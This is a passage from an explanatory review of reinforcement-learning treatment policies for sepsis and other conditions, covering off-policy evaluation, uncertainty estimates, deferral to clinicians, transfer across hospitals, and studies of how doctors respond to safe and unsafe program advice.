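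They also applied five evaluation methods to the trial data, four forms of importance sampling and one direct estimate of the return. Several failed to predict the policies' performance adequately, and the team concludes that researchers can't trust these methods to do so in long-term care. Unlike hospital records, the simulated trial assigned treatments at random with known probabilities, so hidden confounding played no part in these failures. FQE did better in Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator, at least on records with their original timing.

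EpiCare's diseases are not models of real ones. By design, each disease state also has at least one effective treatment, which is not guaranteed in real medicine. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025), which used EpiCare to test another algorithm, notes that the benchmark does not replace clinical validation.

A simulator built from patient records looks more realistic but requires more assumptions about the effects of treatment. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate model to each of 770 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Each model combines simplified equations for the body's response with a neural network that corrects the equations to fit the recorded data. Each model predicts six measurements at any time after a treatment, so policies can choose when to make the next decision as well as which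 doses to give.

The team tested policies on the models of 70 patients. With fixed decision times, the average SOFA score was 7.96 under a policy trained for all patients together, 7.23 under one trained for a group of similar patients, and 6.41 under one trained for the individual. Letting the group policies choose their own decision times lowered the score slightly, to 7.16, but reduced the share of time with lactate below 4 millimoles per litre from 91 to 88 per cent.

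The team trained and tested each individual policy on the same model, fitted to that patient's whole recorded stay, which gave the policy an advantage no hospital could reproduce. Each patient also received only one sequence of treatments, so the predicted response to any other sequence comes from the equations and the network and cannot be checked against the recorded stay.

MedGym's main experiments evaluate policies by running them in the simulator. They don't test whether off-policy estimates would have predicted the results, so they don't add to EpiCare's evidence on that question. A simulator fitted to records can show that a policy fails even when the simulator's assumptions hold, or that it gives dangerous doses to a simulated patient. Good results in the simulator are evidence that a policy would work for real patients only if those assumptions are true of them.

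### Which claims an estimate can support

Gottesman and colleagues argue that researchers can use records to compare decisions clinicians made, but can't expect to find an excellent policy that no clinician ever tried. An off-policy estimate is therefore most useful when the policy makes a limited change to common treatment, the effective sample size is large, and the patients whose treatment matched the policy resemble the rest in severity and length of stay. If doctors familiar with the ward also find no unrecorded reason for the original choices, the estimate can support a trial of the change. PROP-RL's recommendation to give more diuretics in two patient states comes close to meeting these conditions, though it is unclear how similar the patients within each state are.

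The case for a specific number of lives saved is much weaker. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied a mortality of 1 to 2 per cent, but the same method also scored withholding all drugs above ordinary care. Researchers can look for this kind of failure by scoring a random policy and a no-treatment policy alongside their own. They can also check whether the method reproduces the clinicians' actual mortality, as it did for Lee and colleagues, whose estimated and actual figures were both 6.2 per cent. Failing either check is a good reason to reject an estimate, but passing both doesn't validate it for a policy that differs from the clinicians'.

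An average also can't show that a policy is safe for the sickest patients, who contribute least to the estimate when the policy would treat them differently than their doctors did. Lee and colleagues regard retrospective evaluation only as a way to find policies promising enough to justify a prospective study.

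## Can the program tell when its advice is unreliable?

An off-policy estimate describes a policy's average result, but a clinician has to decide how much to trust a recommendation for a particular patient. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the uncertainty of each Q-value, so that the program can withhold its advice or hand over the decision when there is little evidence.

### Two patients with the same prediction

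Suppose a program estimates that two patients each have a 50 per cent chance of survival (all numbers invented). The records contain 2,000 patients like the first, of whom 1,000 survived, and four like the second, of whom two survived. The first patient's true chance is very probably between 48 and 52 per cent, but the second patient's could be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent.

The uncertainty in the first patient's prediction is almost entirely *aleatoric*, meaning that outcomes vary among such patients and would still vary if the program had more records. The second patient's prediction also has a lot of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) explain in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* that high aleatoric uncertainty is a reason for clinicians to watch the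 patient closely, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to give the program's advice little weight.

A standard formula separates the two:

variance of the return = variance of the expected return across plausible models + average variance of the return within each model

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If survival scores 1 and death 0, and the program treats every survival rate as equally likely before it sees the records, the results are:

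| Similar patients in the records | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2499 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.214 | 0.25 |

The totals are identical, so a program that reports only total uncertainty can't distinguish a well-studied gamble from a guess.

### Where calibration can be checked

A predicted probability is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted survival of 80 per cent, 80 per cent survive. A 90 per cent prediction interval is calibrated if it contains the actual outcome for 90 per cent of patients. A Q-value of 0.8 for a treatment in a given state is calibrated if the average return is 0.8 among patients who receive that treatment in that state and are then treated according to the policy being evaluated. Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction useful, since a program that predicts the hospital's average survival rate for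 every patient is also calibrated.

Researchers can check these predictions only for treatments that clinicians gave. Suppose 990 of 1,000 patients in some state received treatment A, with a Q-value of 0.80, and 792 survived. The other ten received treatment B, with a Q-value of 0.95, and seven survived. Across all 1,000 patients, predicted survival is 80.2 per cent and actual survival is 79.9 per cent, so the predictions look accurate. But a policy that picks the highest Q-value will give everyone in that state treatment B, with a predicted survival of 95 per cent, when the only evidence is ten patients with a survival rate of 70 per cent.

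Even the outcomes of patients who received B are an imperfect check on the Q-function. Clinicians chose those patients' later doses, so the outcomes only test the Q-value of B followed by ordinary care. A Q-function that is well calibrated for the clinicians' policy can therefore be badly wrong for a new one.

### Why an ensemble can agree on too little evidence

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the records. The spread of their Q-values is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Dropout* is a substitute that takes less computation. Researchers repeat a single network's prediction many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measure the spread.

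Festor and colleagues combined this idea with *distributional reinforcement learning*, which DistDeD, the dead-end warning method, also uses to estimate a range of outcomes. Their method estimates quantiles of the return repeatedly, with different network parameters each time. It treats disagreement between estimates of the same quantile as epistemic uncertainty, and the distance between quantiles as aleatoric uncertainty. In a small grid world, the researchers kept only about 1 per cent of the recorded moves from the central square, and the method correctly flagged that square as uncertain.

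They then applied it to the AI Clinician's 752 states and 25 treatments. Epistemic uncertainty was mostly low in frequently visited states and high only in rarely visited ones. They proposed showing clinicians a confidence score with each recommendation, but presented the work as a proof of concept and didn't test whether low confidence coincided with wrong Q-values.

*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024), which shares an author with the 2021 study, found a serious flaw in the earlier method. It tested the method on datasets of different sizes from another grid world. The smallest dataset had 25 recorded moves, too few to cover the 80 possible ones. By the end of training, the estimated epistemic uncertainty was small whatever the size of the dataset. The method had measured how far training had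 progressed and missed the uncertainty about how the world behaves.

If a rare treatment was given to four patients and all of them survived, every network that fits the records well will learn a Q-value of 1.00 for it. Training each network on a different random sample of patients hardly helps, because every sampled patient who received the treatment survived. The networks therefore agree almost perfectly on an estimate that is unreliable because it rests on only four patients.

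Valdettaro and Faisal use a Bayesian method instead. They start with a *prior*, an assumption about which transition probabilities are plausible, and update it with the records. They then draw many possible sets of probabilities, calculate the policy's value under each and measure the spread. If every survival rate is equally plausible beforehand, the rare treatment, which all four patients survived, has an estimated survival rate of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.14. The common treatment, which 700 of 1,000 patients survived, has an estimate of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The rare treatment's larger standard deviation reflects how few patients received it, but a program that compares only the averages will still choose it.

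The prior can also make a bad treatment look good. If 100 of 1,000 patients survive one treatment and none of five survive another, the same prior gives estimates of 0.10 and 0.14, so the program ranks the treatment that nobody survived higher. Valdettaro and Faisal found this problem in the sepsis data, where one state had an implausibly high value because the prior allowed for good outcomes that had never occurred. They corrected it by allowing only outcomes in the records, plus death. This correction doesn't change the estimate of 0.83 based on the four lucky survivors, because their recoveries did occur.

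### A "superhuman" policy and its confident predictions

Distributional methods on their own describe how much returns vary according to a fitted model, which may itself be wrong. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, provide a striking example. They divided the sepsis records into one-hour steps and 600 patient states, then built one simulator from 80 per cent of the data and another from the remaining 20 per cent. They trained the policy in the first simulator and ran 10,000 imaginary patients through each:

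| Survival measured at | Policy, training simulator | Policy, test simulator | Clinicians, test simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 99.80% | 88.76% | 85.41% |
| 28 days | 99.95% | 87.08% | 89.57% |

The claim of superhuman performance depends on the 90-day comparison; at 28 days, the policy did worse than the clinicians. Patients alive at 90 days were also alive at 28, so one policy can't have a higher survival rate at 90 days than at 28 in the same patients. The two test results must come from different policies or different simulators. When the team repeated the training on ten random splits of the data, performance in the test simulators fell to about the clinicians' level, so the three-point advantage may reflect one favourable split.

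In the training simulator, the predicted distributions showed near-certain recovery from every starting state, yet about 11 per cent of patients died in the test simulator. The distributions were narrow because they reflected only the variation inside the training simulator. Böck and colleagues also chose treatments by average return and left risk-averse choices for later work, so the distributions didn't make the policy more cautious.

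### A 90 per cent interval from 99 patients

*Conformal prediction* can put an interval around the predictions of any model, however poor. Suppose a model predicts SOFA scores one day ahead. Researchers compare its predictions with the actual scores of 99 *calibration* patients, whose data they kept out of training. They sort the 99 errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 3 points. If the model predicts a score of 7 for a new patient, the 90 per cent interval runs from 4 to 10.

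The method works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. With n calibration patients, the method uses the error ranked 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. A poor model has larger calibration errors, so its intervals are wider.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 80 per cent of patients are mildly ill and the rest are severely ill. If the intervals are right 95 per cent of the time for the first group and only 70 per cent for the second, the overall figure is still 90 per cent. Intervals also add little if the return only records survival or death. For a patient with a 20 per cent risk of death, a 90 per cent interval has to include both outcomes.

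The guarantee also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the new patient and the calibration patients could swap places without changing any probabilities. A new policy violates this condition. Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration patients received treatment A, with errors of up to 3 points, and nine received treatment B, with errors of 4 or more. The 90th smallest error is 3, so the interval extends 3 points either way. If the new policy gives everyone treatment B, that interval will miss every patient who resembles those nine.

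Researchers can reweight the calibration patients to match the new policy, which here means using only the nine who received B. The rule then selects the largest of their nine errors. With eight patients, it would require a ninth smallest error, which does not exist, so no finite interval could guarantee 90 per cent coverage. Over a whole illness, reweighting produces the same extreme weights as importance sampling.

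Much of the research on off-policy intervals concerns a policy's average value. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) is an early attempt to give such intervals for one individual over a sequence of decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the extreme weights by using the recorded rewards for only a few steps, k, and drawing the rest of the return from a learned distribution. The weights then multiply over k decisions instead of the whole illness.

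In simulations with k from 1 to 5, their 90 per cent intervals contained close to 90 per cent of returns. Intervals taken directly from the learned distribution contained too few. The tests involved no patients, and the new policies differed little from the old ones. In one case, the probability of moving between two states rose from 0.4 to 0.5.

The method would be harder to apply in sepsis. According to the theory, the loss of coverage due to errors in the learned distribution shrinks with the square root of γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of steps. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in the main simulations, five steps reduce this loss by 43 per cent, but with the AI Clinician's 0.99, they reduce it by only 2.5 per cent. If the only reward comes at the end of a patient's record, most five-step stretches also contain no reward. The "observed" return for those stretches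 then comes entirely from the learned distribution, so the calibration largely compares the model with itself.

### What to do with an uncertain recommendation

An uncertainty interval is useful only if it changes what someone does. *Estimating treatment effects for time-to-treatment antibiotic stewardship in sepsis* (Liu, Hunold and colleagues, 2023) describes T4, a program for timing antibiotics that uses a simple rule to act on its intervals. T4 predicts how antibiotics would change the patient's SOFA score and uses dropout to put an interval around the prediction. It recommends antibiotics if the whole interval is below zero, such as −3 to −1, and recommends against them if the whole interval is above zero. If the interval includes both negative and positive values, such as −3 to +1, T4 makes neither recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. T4 isn't a reinforcement-learning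 system, but the rule would work for one.

The program can also narrow the options without choosing one. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) describes policies that recommend a set of treatments, including an established type that keeps two treatments when the interval for the difference between them contains zero. With 25 dose combinations, a program might exclude 20 and leave the clinician five. The list must be short enough for a clinician to use, and it is safe only if the program had good evidence for excluding the other options.

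*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) takes a related approach, using conformal calibration to choose a risk threshold that limits the overall rate of unsafe decisions. The guarantee again assumes exchangeability. It applies to the average rate, so the remaining unsafe decisions could still fall mostly on one group of patients.

Sometimes the best response is to request a test, but only if its result could change the treatment. Suppose half the patients in a state have a weak heart and half don't, and the records don't distinguish them. Treatment A saves 50 per cent of those with a weak heart and 90 per cent of the others, while treatment B saves 80 and 60 per cent. Either treatment saves 70 per cent overall, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help the program choose. If an ultrasound scan identified the weak hearts,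 the program could recommend B for those patients and A for the others, which would raise survival to 85 per cent, less any harm from the delay. Adding a measurement may therefore remove uncertainty that looked aleatoric.

### Handing over before it is too late

A program that decides step by step may hand over too late. Each dose can look acceptable while the patient drifts towards a state in which even a good clinician can do little. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, developed a method that compares handing over now with following the policy for one more step. Both options allow for further handovers later. The program defers to the clinician if:

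P(value of following the policy now < value of deferring now − c) > τ

The term c represents the burden on the clinician, and τ is now a threshold for the probability that deferring is better by more than c. To estimate that probability, the program draws many plausible models of how patients change and works backwards from the last step in each. If deferring is better by more than c in 70 of 100 models, the estimate is 0.7, so with τ at 0.5 the program hands over to the clinician. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in intensive care than in chronic illness, which makes handovers more frequent in intensive care.

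They tested the method in a diabetes simulator and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV. In the simulator, each virtual patient gradually changed into a different one over 24 hours, so a policy that suited the patient in the morning could be wrong by evening. In the HIV cases, the program could hand over to a treatment that guidelines or clinical collaborators recommended for possible drug resistance. Higher values are better within each row:

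| Setting | Policy alone | Expert alone | Combination | Decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, switch to second-line drugs | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, different viral subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination had the highest value each time, though its lead over the expert in the first HIV case was barely larger than the statistical error. In that case, ignoring epistemic uncertainty by using a single model of the disease instead of many lowered the value from 14.8 to 9.3, even though the program handed over more often.

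No clinician took part in these comparisons. The diabetes "expert" was another learned policy, and the HIV experts were recommended treatments. The method therefore assumes that whoever takes over will act in a known way. The workload could also be considerable. A simulated diabetes patient needed a decision every 15 minutes, so if the program handed over 40 per cent of decisions, someone would have to take over about 38 times a day.

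### The cost of deferring the hard cases

A model's uncertainty tends to rise when patients most need help. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) lowered the score of a sepsis treatment when the model was uncertain about that treatment. In one patient who died, a case the study describes as typical, the model became less certain as the patient's health began to deteriorate.

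A program that hands every hard case to clinicians may have high accuracy without improving decisions overall. Suppose 80 of 100 decisions are easy, and the program and the clinicians each get 95 per cent of them right. Clinicians get 60 per cent of the 20 hard ones right. If the program makes the easy decisions and clinicians make the hard ones, 88 are right, the same number as if clinicians had made all 100. Reporting only the program's 95 per cent accuracy would hide this, so a fair evaluation has to count the outcomes of all 100 decisions, including those the program handed over.

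The clinician who receives a deferred case may also have seen few similar patients, since the records are thin partly because such patients are rare. Joshi and colleagues warn that deferred decisions may be biased if the expert is biased. For unusual cases with high epistemic uncertainty, they suggest that the clinician consult several experts.

Festor and colleagues expected that measures of uncertainty would let clinicians concentrate on patients for whom the program's advice was uncertain and leave the rest to the program. This is dangerous if the program gives wrong advice with low uncertainty, because clinicians would examine those cases least.

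### When every model shares the same bias

Hidden confounding produces this kind of false confidence. In the earlier example of 200 invented patients, the database didn't record severity, so a helpful treatment appeared to cut survival from 80 to 59 per cent.

The members of an ensemble trained on random samples of these patients would give somewhat different estimates of the effect, with a 95 per cent interval of about −33 to −9 points. Since the whole range indicates harm, a rule like T4's would advise against a treatment that saves lives. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. With 200,000 patients, it would run from −21.4 to −20.6.

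The predictions would also pass a calibration check, because new patients under the same doctors would survive at the predicted rates, whether treated or not. The error would appear only after the hospital adopted the policy and withheld treatment from everyone. Conformal reweighting wouldn't help, because it relies on treatment probabilities from the same incomplete records. Timing errors can have the same effect if every model in the ensemble learns from the same misaligned data.

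To expose a bias that the models share, researchers have to vary the assumptions the models have in common. The sensitivity analysis of these 200 patients did this by varying Λ, the limit on hidden influences. A program that used the resulting survival ranges would defer to the clinician with Λ at 4, because the ranges overlap, but would advise against treatment with Λ at 2. Whether the program defers when it should therefore depends on the chosen value of Λ.

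## What happens when these policies meet other hospitals, clinicians and patients?

A Q-value describes how patients fared when the hospitals in the training data gave them a treatment. Another hospital has different patients, records the same measurements differently, and provides different care after each decision. Statisticians call a result *transportable* if it still holds in the new setting.

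The same treatment advice can be right at one hospital and wrong at another, even if the patients are identical, because later care differs. Suppose one hospital always has a doctor on the ward, and 80 per cent of patients survive if the doctor delays a vasopressor, compared with 78 per cent if the drug starts at once. At a second hospital, the doctor may take an hour to arrive, so delay lowers survival to 70 per cent, while starting at once still gives 78 per cent. A policy learned at the first hospital would recommend delay at both, and at the second, eight more patients in every hundred would die than if the drug started at once.

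Many tests of learned policies use records from other hospitals, whose doctors never saw the policies' advice. Other studies show the advice to doctors treating simulated patients, and some small trials have used a program's choices in the care of real patients. For sepsis, most of the evidence still comes from records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, warns that estimates from records may not hold in other settings or after clinical practice changes.

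### When to start vasopressin: a rule tested on records from 227 hospitals

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. No randomised trial has settled when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from data on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule indicates whether to start vasopressin or withhold it.

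The team then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Doctors had treated all of them in the ordinary way, and their habits differed a great deal:

| Records | Patients | Clinicians started vasopressin | Rule would start it | Norepinephrine dose when clinicians started | Dose when rule would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 3,056 | 48% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
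| 208 US hospitals (eICU) | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pittsburgh region | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The doses are medians in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The rule recommends vasopressin for nearly all patients regardless of hospital, so it would change practice far more in Pittsburgh than in Boston. In Boston, it would start the drug later than clinicians did, at a median of five hours after the onset of shock instead of four.

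The databases also seem to record some things differently. In Pittsburgh, 57 per cent of patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 1 per cent in Boston. It is hard to believe that patients in septic shock really differed that much, so most of the ventilators were probably missing from the Boston records or lost when the team extracted the data. The rule uses ventilation as one of its measurements.

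For each hour, the team checked whether the clinician had done what the rule recommended. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when care matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). If that ratio applied to a whole stay, it would lower a mortality of 40 per cent to about 35 per cent.

The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents this association as an effect. Natalie Achamallah, the clinician interviewed for the article, said that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions, but she took the study to show that starting vasopressin earlier improves outcomes.

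The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients, but clinicians started the drug in the recommended hour for only 338 of them, or about 4 per cent. The odds ratio comes mostly from patients whose care matched the rule in some hours but not in others.

### Could better care explain the lower mortality?

The OVISS records don't include the source of each infection or when doctors brought it under control, for instance by draining an abscess. A team that drains an abscess promptly may also start vasopressin promptly, and its patients would do better even if the drug's timing made no difference. Kalimouttou and colleagues accept that closer attention from staff could explain some of the benefit.

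The paper reports an E-value of 1.46. A hidden cause that made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely, and death less likely by the same factor, could explain the whole association. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would be enough for the interval to include no effect. The paper describes a hidden cause that raises both agreement and mortality, which would conceal a benefit. A cause that raises one and lowers the other, as prompt drainage might, is more worrying because it could create a false appearance of benefit.

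The researchers also tested for an association that shouldn't exist. Following the rule shouldn't affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour, and the odds ratio for this was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. The interval includes 1, as it should, but it also includes 1.23, which is as far from no effect as the reported benefit, an odds ratio of 0.81, is in the other direction. The check was therefore too imprecise to rule out a false association as large as the reported benefit.

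A second check applied a crude rule that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock begins. Agreement with this rule was not associated with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), which counts against reading OVISS as evidence that starting earlier is simply better. If the benefit is real, it depends on choosing the right patients and the right hour, and the evidence for that comes from the fewest patients.

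The result also depends on design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was also not significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward the same weight. When the team added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the Pittsburgh analysis, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

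The reward may favour vasopressin. It was based on hospital mortality, lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review of the drug, reports that large trials have confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine but have not shown that it lowers mortality overall. If the reward favours lower norepinephrine doses, as seems likely, vasopressin can increase the reward by reducing that dose, whether or not the patient survives.

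*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, calls the mortality benefit higher than expected and urges caution. It cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs had a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. A fall in mortality from 40 to 35 per cent is a relative risk of 0.88, near the most favourable end of that interval. But the trials tested whether the drug helps at all, and starting it at the right time could reduce deaths by more than the trials' average.

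*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial of timing that could settle part of this. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch, in a random order, between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. (The printed abstract gives milligrams, evidently a misprint.) The main outcome is death within 28 days. Lower mortality under the early strategy would support earlier treatment, but a comparison of two fixed thresholds doesn't test the OVISS rule, which also takes account of time, SOFA and lactate.

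### Ventilator settings in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic

A study of VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings, appeared in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. The designers trained VentPilot on patient records and intensive-care doctors' preferences. They developed it using data from 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, summarises the study in an essay for Nonalgorithmic, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

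After weighting for recorded differences, patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Clinicians chose all the ventilator settings. A separate analysis with fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but it scored results by VentPilot's reward rather than in ventilator-free days, so it does not confirm either figure.

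Bihorac points out that agreement with a program may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. A modest imbalance is enough to produce the Mayo figure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that easy patients average 20 ventilator-free days and difficult ones 8, whatever settings they receive. If 65 per cent of the patients whose care resembled the advice were easy, against 40 per cent of the rest, the first group would average 15.8 days and the second 12.8, a difference of 3.0 days with no contribution from the program. Weighting removes the imbalance only if the records show which patients were easy.

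The larger benefit also came from the smaller group, at the hospital where the team did its internal validation. Prediction models of all kinds often have a smaller effect elsewhere, and here it could reflect different patients, different clinical habits or chance.

### Checking for obviously dangerous advice

Whatever the best dose may be, some doses are plainly dangerous, and researchers can count how often a policy recommends them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. They defined four hazards with the help of clinical experts:

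- little or no treatment for very low blood pressure
- the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure
- no fluid despite low pressure in both the arteries and the large veins
- the maximum fluid dose for a patient already overloaded with fluid

In MIMIC-III, about 2.2 per cent of clinicians' decisions were hazardous by one of these definitions. The AI Clinician recommended three of the hazards less often than clinicians did, with no significant difference for the third hazard listed. The team then retrained the program, subtracting 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision. Its hazardous recommendations fell from 6 per cent below the clinicians' total to 12 per cent below.

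That still left 18,929 hazardous recommendations among 984,269 decisions, all of which a ban on the four combinations would have removed.

Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may also have been sensible. They gave little or no treatment in 54 per cent of cases of very low blood pressure, and those patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate. The researchers suggest that doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, a program that treats every such patient would score better on this test but might give some of them a drug they don't need.

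No clinician or patient used the system in this study, and the study's estimates of overall benefit are hard to believe. It estimated a value of 0 for the clinicians' policy and 90 for the retrained program. If the scale still runs from −100 for death to +100 for survival, as it did originally, a value of 0 means that half the patients died, but fewer than a quarter died in the original AI Clinician data.

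### How doctors respond to safe and unsafe advice

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes a contradiction in the sepsis literature. Estimates from records show lower mortality when doctors' treatment matches the learned policies, but clinicians who see the recommendations often find them spurious. A possible reason is that the records contain little information about what the treatments do. In the paper's preliminary experiments, giving a model each patient's treatment did not significantly improve its predictions of how severe the illness would become.

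*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether doctors catch bad advice. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six septic "patients", the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation, then chose again. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. The researchers had written all six, but the doctors believed the recommendations came from a real system that had done well on past records.

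Doctors were asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, but the 29 per cent for safe ones does not.

Real systems would presumably give unsafe advice less often than one time in three. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors responded at the same rates, they would reject 41 or 42 of the unsafe ones and let eight or nine through. They would also reject about 275 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly nine out of ten rejections would be of safe advice.

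Rejecting advice doesn't mean that it had no influence. The researchers also measured how far each doctor's dose moved towards the recommendation:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. An equal share does more damage when the advice is extreme. A doctor who planned a vasopressor dose of 0.2 and moves a tenth of the way towards a recommended 1.2 will give 0.3, half as much again. The same share of the way towards a recommended 0.3 changes the dose only to 0.21. (These doses are invented.)

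Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the doctors, recorded 37 per cent more glances at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But the doctors did not look more at the program's explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. This casts some doubt on the hope that explanations will expose bad advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier experiment with 24 patient scenarios, found that the AI Clinician's suggestions shifted doctors' prescriptions, but that adding a simple explanation did not shift them further.

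Errors were easier to catch in the simulation than they would be on a ward, because the unsafe doses were extreme and nobody was in a hurry. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of doses may have inflated how often doctors stopped the unsafe ones. A dose that is wrong by a third, for a reason the chart doesn't show, would be much harder to spot.

Doctors may also be most open to advice where they are least able to check it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, five clinicians discussed a sepsis case. They were sceptical of advice on the first fluids and antibiotics, which protocols cover, but more receptive to advice on later fluids, steroids and the choice of vasopressor, provided they trusted the data. Five clinicians are too few to establish a general pattern, but their views are relevant because most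 of the learned policies give advice on later fluids and vasopressors.

### A policy that nobody evaluated

If doctors accept some recommendations and refuse others, patients receive neither the program's policy nor the doctors' usual one. They receive a mixture:

probability of treatment a = P(program recommends a and doctor accepts) + P(doctor refuses and chooses a)

Researchers evaluate the program's policy and compare it with the clinicians'. A mixture of the two can be worse than either, because a Q-value is calculated on the assumption that the same policy will choose the later treatments.

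In an invented example, the program gives little fluid and then an early vasopressor, and 80 per cent of patients survive. Doctors on their own give generous fluid and no vasopressor, and 75 per cent survive. Little fluid without the vasopressor leaves patients short of both, so only 60 per cent survive, and generous fluid with the vasopressor gives 70 per cent. If doctors accept each recommendation 70 per cent of the time, independently, survival is:

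0.49 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.60 + 0.21 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.75 = 0.73

An evaluation from records would have estimated a gain of 5 points, but the hospital would see a loss of about 2 points. Such partial acceptance is realistic. When *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* showed sepsis recommendations to intensive-care clinicians, some of them followed only part of the advice.

The mixture can also be better than either policy if doctors refuse mainly the bad advice, as they did in the simulation. The result depends on when doctors refuse, which can change as they come to trust the program or tire of checking it. Records that predate the program contain no refusals, so only a study in which doctors use the program can measure the mixture.

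### Patients treated on a program's advice

Diabetes was an early setting for tests on real patients, partly because blood sugar responds within hours and staff can correct a bad dose. In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* paper, Guangyu Wang and colleagues introduced RL-DITR, a program that recommends insulin doses, and tested it on 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The patients' average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

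The trial had no comparison group. Hospital patients usually improve when doctors adjust their insulin every day, so an unknown part of the fall would have happened anyway. Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. If 17 per cent of patients treated this way had severe low blood sugar, a group of 16 would still have no cases about one time in twenty. The trial shows that the system can run on a ward and that its advice wasn't grossly wrong for these patients.

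Experiments are easier to justify when a poor choice does little harm, as with a text message. The REINFORCE trial, which Julie Lauffenburger and colleagues published in 2024, randomly assigned 60 people with diabetes to receive either no messages or messages chosen by a program that learned which kinds prompted each person to take their tablets. Adherence, measured by electronic pill bottles, was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Because assignment was random, the difference can be attributed to the messages. But the comparison group received none, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the learning and how much from being reminded.

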